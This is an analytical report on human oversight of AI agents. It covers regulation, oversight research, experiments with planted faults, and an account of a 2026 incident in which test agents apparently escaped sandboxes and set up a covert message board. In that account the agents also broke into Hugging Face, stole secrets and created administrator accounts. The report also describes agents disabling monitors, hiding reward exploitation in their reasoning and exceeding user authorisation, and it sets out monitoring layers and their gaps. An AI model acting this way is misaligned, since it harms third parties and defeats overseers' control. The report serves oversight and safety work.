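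AESIA usually recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system, which makes the overseer an approver rather than a watcher. In its guide, AESIA is also more cautious than the EDPS about planted errors. Its example is a system that proposes a wrong insulin dose to see whether the doctor notices, which AESIA would allow only in a test environment because it could harm a patient in real use. But overseers who know they are in a test may pay more attention than they would on an ordinary shift. With an AI agent, a company could reduce both problems by adding fake entries to the watcher's log without making the agent do anything, provided it revealed each test before anyone acted on the fake entry elsewhere.

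A technical standard may eventually settle more of these questions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it has asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard on human oversight. Companies that follow such a standard can get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume they meet the requirements it covers.

The German standards body DIN lists a draft of the standard as published on 7 August 2026, with public comments open until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The standard may therefore help more with designing stop controls than with scheduling watchers.

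To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some AI standards could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. Comments would then have to wait for the next version. If this applies to the oversight standard, someone who asks for a limit on how long a watch can last could wait a long time.

Even a detailed standard would need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system well enough. Measuring how often overseers catch planted problems, and how often they raise false alarms, could resolve part of this difficulty, but the Act does not require anyone to do so.

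### Whether oversight excuses bad systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them. It also argues that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate, because officials can point to a human who is supposed to catch the errors. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

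IBM's Watson for Oncology illustrates the danger. The EDPS reports that it recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. In its checklist, the EDPS holds that a system isn't ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

One reply to Green is that his first objection applies to untested overseers. Suppose an organisation assigns and trains people to watch an AI agent, and they catch 180 of 200 planted problems. The organisation then has evidence that they can do the job, which is much of what Green asks for. It can also decide before the test not to deploy the agent if they catch fewer than, say, 170.

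This reply works best when each failure is visible on its own and the watcher has time to stop it. It is much weaker for a hiring system that rejects too many older applicants, because each rejection may look reasonable and the pattern appears only across thousands of decisions. Planted tests also cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

The second objection mostly still holds. A high test score shows that watchers notice problems, but not that the system is worth using or that the people it affects have accepted it. The score could even make a bad system easier to defend. The objection matters less for an agent that writes a company's internal software than for an algorithm that decides who gets welfare payments.

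Johann Laux's proposal of "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS describes, covers some of what testing leaves out. Organisations would have to justify their systems, rotate overseers so that they don't grow too close to the organisation, publish the results of tests of their oversight, and answer to the courts. The drawback of rotation is that experienced watchers are sometimes better at recognising problems.

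### When neither control nor oversight is enough

Manheim and Homewood argue that laws use "human oversight" for two different things. They define control as operational work done before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy, and it detects failures, corrects them or creates incentives to avoid them. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. A watcher who sees a problem but cannot stop it therefore provides oversight without control.

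Different systems allow different kinds of supervision. A car's fuel injector works too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers understand it well enough to build in limits. A bank may discover a fraudulent payment too late to prevent it but in time to reverse it.

Some systems allow neither kind. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an AI model that changes the code of complex software. Automated tests can catch some faults, but Manheim and Homewood don't think watching the changes in real time is meaningful, because even the software's developers often can't tell what a change will do. Adding a watcher does not make a system safe if nobody can specify adequate limits, recognise a failure in time or undo the harm.

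The paper acknowledges that the distinction is not always clear, since a factory line with a human inspector could count as a machine under oversight or as a single system with its own control. The paper is also a conceptual argument and does not measure how many AI systems are impossible to supervise. Still, it reaches the useful practical conclusion that whoever deploys a system should have to show that the supervision is sufficient for each risk, not simply state that a human is involved.

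To evaluate supervision where nothing better is available, the authors suggest multiplying three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation

If watchers can see 80% of the relevant activity, detect 90% of the problems in it and correct 75% of those, they correct 54% of all problems (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75). This figure needs checking again whenever the system's use changes. For example, a self-driving car that relies on an adult to take over is no longer adequately supervised if it starts carrying children alone.

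### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) quotes her related point that people are not good at jumping into an emergency at the last minute.

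Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to the Tempe crash, after which prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Investigators had blamed both the operator and Uber. Htin's example of social workers who use predictive software is clearer. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow the software and it discriminates.

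Giving someone the sole duty of noticing problems could make them more likely to be blamed unfairly for missing one. If an employer knows that its watchers caught 90% of problems in a test, and it expects 50 problems a year, it should expect them to miss about five even if they perform as well as they did in the test. The employer accepted those misses when it deployed the system. Watchers should still answer for things within their control, such as leaving the post or falsifying a record.

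The EDPS recommends that investigators ask why a system produced more alerts than a person could handle before asking why the person missed one. A written response plan protects a watcher who follows it more than a watcher who departs from it for a good reason, so the organisation should decide in advance how it will treat such departures.

Htin wants negligence law to shift more responsibility to companies. He starts from a formula that some US courts use, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and

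B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a second watcher costs $150,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $20 million loss from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is 0.01 × $20 million, or $200,000, so a company that doesn't hire the second watcher would be negligent.

The Hand formula's burden of precaution (B) and probability of harm (P) are hard to estimate for AI systems. If a hospital uses AI because it can find tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor may be unable to check its findings with reasonable effort. A court applying the formula might then find nobody negligent, even though the hospital relied on the doctor as a safeguard.

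Htin would therefore require deployers to design the overseer's job around human abilities and to train people for the system's failures. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they could show that they had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both would have to monitor systems and report failures, which would also improve estimates of P. But a developer could follow a standard on paper and still produce a system that nobody can supervise. Courts would need to see how overseers had performed, including how often they caught planted problems and whether they could stop the system in time.

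## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about alerts and responses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. They investigated one alert in June and let the test continue. After another alert in July, they repaired the damage and restarted their tests two days later.

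The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments, and left out some of its commercial models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face.

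On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident with a dated list of events. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour independently and published their own report the same day. The dates of the alerts and responses in the table come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | None described |
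| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep (a search for open connections) in the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared software service, and monitoring raised an alert | Responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
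| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | None described |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None described |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
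| 20 July | Investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, blocked the test completely and cut network connections |

### Three warnings before the break-in

The team that saw the message board in late May had two of the plainest warning signs in the record, because the agents were supposed to work separately and, in many cases, without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the wider implications were not yet understood. The leaders who handled the July outage needed this information but did not know the message board existed.

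May was probably the best time to act. The research model that later did most of the damage was being trained in May and June, while agents had access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI found that this training rewarded some of the behaviour that caused trouble in July, such as probing the computer systems around a task. Stopping a single test in late June would not have undone what the model had already learned.

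On 27 June, the responders worked out that agents in ExploitGym were using the shared software service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The failure came at the next step, when on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

OpenAI does not give their reasons. One possible reason is that agents must hack software in ExploitGym, so much of what they do looks alarming even when they stay within the test. A trigger such as "the agent appears to be attacking something" would fire constantly, and staff would learn to ignore it. A trigger based on where the agent is acting would work better. The sample plan described earlier freezes an agent that tries to use a machine outside its list. It would probably have applied here because a port sweep tries connections across a network.

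The decision may have seemed more reasonable that day than it does in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how many other alerts the same staff were handling or how many turned out to be harmless. But by 27 June, agents had already given themselves administrator access to the software service, and they kept using it for another week.

The response on 5 July was much stronger. Responders found the administrator access, took the service offline the same day and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. They also told the company that makes the software. OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online early on 6 July, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board.

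However, this mostly treated the problem as a fault in the software. The agents still had the same impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways around them. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. A stricter restart condition would have required someone to explain why the agents had attacked the service, as well as how.

The leaders in July lacked information that other people at the company had. The June responders had described the message board a week before the outage, and a team had seen it about a month before that. OpenAI attributes part of the difficulty to how organisations divide up incidents. Strange agent behaviour does not fit neatly under "security" or "safety", and specialist teams may each see only part of it.

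OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some missed early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in its shorter post it wrote that they "should have".

### From the break-in to containment

OpenAI describes no alert of its own between 8 and 18 July, although there were clear signs in the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. One agent wrote "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and that this was arguably unauthorised. Others read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in.

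OpenAI already had AI systems that read such reasoning and flag bad behaviour. It used them on much of its training and internal coding work, but not on these tests. The most dangerous tests therefore had fewer safeguards than ordinary products and less monitoring than everyday coding work.

Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer, and for several days the two companies investigated the same events separately. They made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

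The alert on 19 July came six days after the Hugging Face intrusion, so no response to it could have prevented that harm. But agents were now moving through OpenAI's own network, and a faster response would have limited the damage there. OpenAI's timeline gives these times (UTC):

- 12:03: the monitoring tool raises an alert.
- 14:43: agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some that belong to the monitoring tool itself.
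- 15:59: agents gain full control of one of the underlying machines.
- 16:48: an agent creates an administrator account.
- 17:37: responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.
- 00:55 the next day: responders delete the administrator account.

The first stop therefore came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and nearly everything on the list happened in between. OpenAI says it stopped the runs "shortly after investigating the initial alert", but its timeline does not show when a person first looked at the alert or when someone decided to act, so readers cannot tell which step was slow. An organisation that wants to improve its response needs to record those times.

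Containing the incident took much longer than stopping the first runs. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. OpenAI then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Someone with the authority to stop a model therefore also needs a reliable list of where it is running.

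### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before July, according to its technical report. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also has sections on detecting incidents, sorting them by urgency, responding to them and reporting them to outsiders. The company is now adding a procedure for misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. The procedure is meant to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can pause a run and who can approve restarting it.

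For the most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, the system now pages people at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. They can also end the experiment themselves.

The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop a run, whereas in June the run continued unless someone found a good enough reason to stop it. The rule also sets a deadline, which would have helped on 19 July if the alert had counted as severe.

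It is less clear whether the rule would have changed the decision in June, because it depends on what "false positive" means. The responders knew that the activity came from an authorised test. They would have let the run continue if they counted anything from such a test as a false positive, but would have had to pause it if the term meant that no agent had crossed a boundary. OpenAI could settle this by adding examples to the rule, such as the June alert.

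In August, the plan still had no working default for unanswered pages. OpenAI said it was building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answered. By late October, some critical alerts could pause the affected work while people investigated.

Stopping the agents has also become faster. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the computing system that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch.

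Alerts typically reach responders within 15 minutes. If responders then take the full 30 minutes to decide and the stop takes 35 seconds, about 46 minutes pass between the first alert and the end of the model's output. Almost all of that time goes to relaying the alert and deciding what to do. Making the off switch ten times faster would save about half a minute, while deciding in 10 minutes instead of 30 would save 20.

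### The September incident

On 20 September, a research model in training got onto the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

This is much better than in July, when agents had internet access for more than 11 days before the alert that led to containment. But the available figures measure different parts of the two responses:

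| | July incident | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to alert | About 11½ days | Up to 15 minutes |
| From alert to a person's review | No figure in OpenAI's timeline | 3 minutes |
| From alert to the first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes | No figure in the news coverage |

Human review of an alert does not by itself limit harm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that the team could investigate while the training run was still under way. That helps in understanding a problem, but it also means that review started before containment was complete. The 18 minutes from breach to review are good evidence of fast detection and a working pager, but they do not show how quickly the model lost its access.

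OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after work to strengthen security. Unlike an emergency stop, which cuts off one model to end the current incident, a pause like this keeps other models from using the same gap before someone closes it. In early July, OpenAI had not paused its tests long enough to do this.

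OpenAI had also slowed down after the Hugging Face incident. It paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives another reason for the slowdown, early evidence that Astra, the company's next model, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. This makes it hard to say how long OpenAI would have paused for the incident alone.

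OpenAI said that its pause in training had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers had comparable standards. Anthropic cited the same collective-action problem when it removed its own general pledge to pause.

Other developers have reported similar incidents since July, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. It said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), in which the Greek technology site InfoCom relays TechCrunch's reporting.

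A delay like this has an advantage over a pause that starts after a model has escaped, because it can come before any harm. But if no incident caused the delay, outsiders cannot tell which warning sign would lead Anthropic to delay again. Comparing the lengths of Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's 11-day pause does not show which company responds better to a warning, because only OpenAI's pause was a response to one.

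### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system in which software does all the continuous watching. As NDTV Profit explains the stages, each one examines fewer cases in more detail:

1. **Screening.** Small programs called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of some false alarms.
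2. **AI review.** Another AI model reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and use of tools. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
3. **AI investigation.** An AI agent looks into the flagged cases. It can check what a test was for, read earlier transcripts and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the transcripts with network logs and records of past incidents.
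4. **Human response.** If the investigating agent decides that a case may need intervention, the system alerts people on OpenAI's security and training teams.

The people in the last stage are on call, so they don't have to keep a long watch, but they only hear about problems that every earlier stage passes on. If each of the three automated stages passed on 90% of the real problems it received, the responders would hear about 73% of those that reached the first stage (0.9³).

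As a partial check on the first stage, OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes classify as harmless. If the probes miss a single bad action, there is only a 5% chance that the reviewer will see it. If they miss 20 separate ones, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be in the sample (1 − 0.95²⁰). The sample can also show how often the probes miss problems, provided the reviewer recognises them. Most of the hospital studies of human monitor watchers lacked this measurement.

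OpenAI sends some of its most sensitive work straight to the AI reviewer, without using the probes first. This work includes all reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, in which a model learns from rewards, and its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer checks the work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its notes to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which suggests that an agent on a long task can currently work for longer than that without being checked.

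The monitoring also runs separately from the work it checks, so training does not have to wait for each investigation. This means an agent can keep acting while the system decides whether to call someone. Requiring approval before every action would prevent this, but would probably be far too slow for training.

OpenAI has another reason for keeping monitoring and training apart. When a monitor catches a model misbehaving in training, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged, because lowering it might teach the model to hide its reasoning instead of behaving better. OpenAI says it has seen agents keep exploiting rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. The drawback is that the model may still be rewarded for the bad behaviour.

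OpenAI handles alerts about customers' use of its most capable models differently. When its monitoring flags a case, the system can pause the conversation, where the product supports it, and let the user review what happened. Businesses can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI does not routinely send these cases to its own staff. A company that relies on this arrangement still has to decide who will respond outside working hours and what that person may switch off.

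OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes new measures that make a fast response less critical. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, behind several separate barriers, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. An agent that gets through one barrier should meet another, which gives responders more time. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers, to find gaps before a model in an ordinary training run does.

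### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI tested the new monitoring system on the recorded activity from July. It alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that warning would have given responders time to intervene before the agents reached outside services.

This is encouraging because it suggests the signs were clear enough for software to find. The July failure also happened partly because no such monitor was running on the tests. OpenAI has fixed that by monitoring all reinforcement learning runs and tests that involve models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

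However, the 30 minutes may not start at the first sign of trouble. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted internal data from Hugging Face. A lead of "more than 30 hours" fits better if the 30 minutes are counted from late on 9 July, when agents got past the sandbox. If so, the replay shows a quick alert after a serious breach, but the earlier internet access and message board might have justified an alert the day before.

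During its investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned from the July events to improve how its monitoring techniques detected this type of behaviour. If the system in the replay included those improvements, the test partly measured how well it recognised a case OpenAI had prepared it for. The system would not have that advantage with a new kind of incident.

The news reports of the replay give no false-alarm rate. A system that paged the security team every hour would also have raised an alert in time, but the team might have ignored it. Judging the result requires knowing how many alerts the same settings produce in an ordinary week and what share of them are real.

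A replay also doesn't test how people respond to an alert. On 27 June, responders received an alert, investigated it and found the message board, but the run continued. An alert on 9 July might have led to the same decision. OpenAI could test the human response with an unannounced drill.

Live agents, unlike recorded ones, can react to being monitored. In October, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had disabled or weakened monitoring during internal coding work. If an agent can switch off a monitor, a second alarm needs to sound when that monitor goes silent. OpenAI similarly concluded after July that security controls in general should be independent, so that a single failure does not disable them all.

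OpenAI also decides which incidents to disclose. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

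In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports of misaligned behaviour, starting with six cases. It warned that the cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs. The 15-minute detection in September likewise does not show how often detection succeeds, because it is one success from an unknown number of attempts. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic and has testers try to defeat the monitors. Results from that work, including counts of misses and false alarms, would be a better guide to future incidents than another replay of a past one.

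## Whether people can watch AI agents at their speed and number

OpenAI's software watches continuously and calls a person only for the cases it escalates. If people followed the agents directly instead, a large AI developer would need thousands of watchers. In two experiments in 2026, people who oversaw coding agents missed most of the faults that researchers had planted. Neither experiment tested trained, dedicated watchers with a written response plan, so the results are better evidence about users and approvers than about dedicated watchers.

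### Planted faults and dangerous commands

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the larger experiment, which tested people who approve the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

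Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action is safe enough to run. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It missed 116, of which the testers refused six, or about 5%. Using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Those who clicked through quickly may also have been the ones who reached 50 requests, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the result to support making the classifier the default, and does not say how often the testers refused harmless commands. Still, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious.

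In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied subtler faults. They had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults (39%). For 34 of the 43 faults they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

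Most participants did check the code, but often in a way that could not reveal the fault:

| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without this kind of targeted testing. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases participants produced evidence of the fault but misread it, and in four they recognised the fault but did not fix it.

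Participants fixed 28% of the faults in the first three tasks. The researchers then showed them their results, and they fixed 51% in the last three. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, but no more frequent. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task in which the agent's code failed the checks. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that people miss more problems when they have seen few recently.

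### People overseeing web-browsing agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that operate a web browser. In its first study, 12 employees of a technology company used such an agent for three everyday tasks, and 16 of 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong result. In one, a participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

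The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 people found errors faster with it than with the old display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the test could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but an organisation that judged the new display by speed or confidence alone would overrate it.

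*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its 22 participants visited websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. They did half of the 16 tasks themselves, and for the other half they watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent and could pause or reject its actions. The paper's text says oversight helped in 14 tasks, but its results table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two.

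Part of this improvement came from the agent. In its own test, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, people overseeing Operator avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. This suggests that a pause at the right moment helps people avoid manipulation.

Participants often ended a task because Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and not because they had identified the manipulation. A watcher with a low threshold for stopping an agent would do much the same, but stopping a real agent, unlike rejecting a recording, delays somebody's work. Participants also reported noticing fewer manipulations than when they worked alone, because they looked mainly at whatever the agent had selected.

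### How users approve and interrupt agents

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in everyday use. Since most requests are harmless, this does not prove that users are careless. But 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission system or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files.

Anthropic's figures, described in Brightmoor (2026), *The Data Is In, and It's Weird*, show that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt it when something seems unusual.

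Experienced users may therefore be shifting from approving each step to watching and intervening. But their higher interruption rate does not show that they catch more problems, because users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing and have less need to interrupt it.

### What differs from watching a pool or a heart trace

Anyone trained to read a heart trace can see when the heart has stopped, but an agent's harmful step can look like competent work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from its log of incidents. One agent, asked to clean up old branches (separate versions of a program's code), also tried to delete branches on a remote server. Another met a login error and searched through files for other credentials that might work. Both were trying to finish the job. Their actions were wrong because the user had not authorised them, which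 a watcher cannot tell from the command alone.

AI agents also produce far more for people to read. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

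Suppose a watcher follows ten agents, each of which takes an action every ten seconds. That is one action a second, the same pace as the pointer in Mackworth's clock test, but the watcher has to understand a command instead of noticing a jump in the pointer. If the watcher reads 250 words a minute, they can read an average of 25 words a minute from each agent.

People cope by taking shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortcut saves a lot of reading but fails when the tests do not cover the fault, as in the experiment with hidden faults.

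An agent's explanation of its actions may also be misleading. In the browser study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before the classifier judges an action, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. The classifier did worse when Anthropic left in the explanations and the results of the agent's actions. A watcher's display could show the action first and the explanation only on request, although that could make unfamiliar work harder to follow.

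An agent that can tell when a person is watching may behave well only during that time. Some of OpenAI's agents have hidden misbehaviour or disabled monitoring. Spot checks should therefore be hard for the agent to predict, and the watcher needs records that the agent cannot edit.

### How many watchers it would take

Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. If each person works 36 hours a week, that requires about 4.7 people. If they rest for half of every shift, as in Mackworth's half-hour pattern, it requires about 9.3. Neither figure allows for holidays, illness or training.

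Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once in 2026. At ten agents per watcher, that many agents would need 3,000 posts and 28,000 people. The number depends heavily on how many agents one person can watch:

| Agents per watcher | Posts | People, without rest periods | People, if half of each shift is rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 140,000 | 280,000 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 14,000 | 28,000 |
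| 50 | 600 | 2,800 | 5,600 |
| 100 | 300 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 140 | 280 |

If each watcher costs $100,000 a year, 28,000 watchers cost $2.8 billion a year. At 1,000 agents per watcher, the cost falls to $28 million, but a watcher who divides their time equally can look at each agent for only 3.6 seconds an hour.

No experiment described here measured how many agents a dedicated watcher can follow. In the earlier hospital experiment, people watching 48 heart patients were more often late to report an emergency, and a heart trace is much simpler than an agent's log. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which those who did a lot of AI oversight had 12% more mental fatigue. It also suggested that productivity may start to fall once people use four or more AI tools at once. Those workers were using AI in their own jobs, so the four-tool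 figure does not apply directly to dedicated watchers, but it is a reason to test ten agents per watcher before relying on that ratio.

Review after the work is finished can also become a bottleneck. The Decoder reports that this has already happened with human code review at Anthropic.

### Watching everything, watching samples or answering alerts

A company could have people watch every agent, watch only some runs, or respond when software raises an alert. To compare these designs for the same 30,000 agents, assume that:

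- People catch 40% of the harmful actions they watch, about the rate in the experiment with hidden faults.
- Each watcher follows ten agents, and half of every shift is rest.
- The riskiest 1% of runs contain half of all harmful actions, and the company can identify those runs in advance.
- An automated monitor catches 83% of harmful actions, and the people who respond to its alerts stop 90% of those in time.

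| | Harmful actions stopped, out of 100 | Delay | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People watch every agent | 40 | Seconds to minutes | 28,000 |
| People watch a random 1% of runs | 0.4 | Seconds to minutes in the watched runs | 280 |
| People watch the riskiest 1% of runs | 20 | Seconds to minutes in the watched runs | 280 |
| Software raises alerts and people respond | 75 | Minutes, or longer if nobody is free | About 100 to 5,800 |

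The range in the last row depends on how often alerts need a person. OpenAI's Codex has a similar AI reviewer that decides whether the agent may act outside its restricted working area. Claw Times reports OpenAI's figures, in which the reviewer rejected seven of 720 requests to do so, and the agent stopped for the user in three of those seven cases. At that rate, if each of the 30,000 agents makes one request an hour, people receive 125 cases an hour. At five minutes per case, about ten people are busy at any time, which requires a staff of about 100. If each agent makes a request every minute, the company needs 60 times as many people.

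The 40% detection rate is the least certain assumption, since trained watchers with clear triggers might do much better. But even if watchers caught 75% of harmful actions, this design would need about five times as many people as the most expensive version of the alert system. The design makes more sense for a few dangerous runs than for a whole company.

Watching a random sample of runs stops almost no harm, but it shows how often problems occur and which kinds the monitor misses. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, because it leads to changes in the AI system or how people use it rather than interventions in single cases. Watching the riskiest runs stops more harm, but only if the company identifies them correctly. In July 2026, OpenAI did not use its existing reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

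The monitor's 83% catch rate comes from Anthropic's test of its classifier on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed the other 17%, but with so few cases, the true miss rate for problems of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate, particularly because the classifier did not check file edits.

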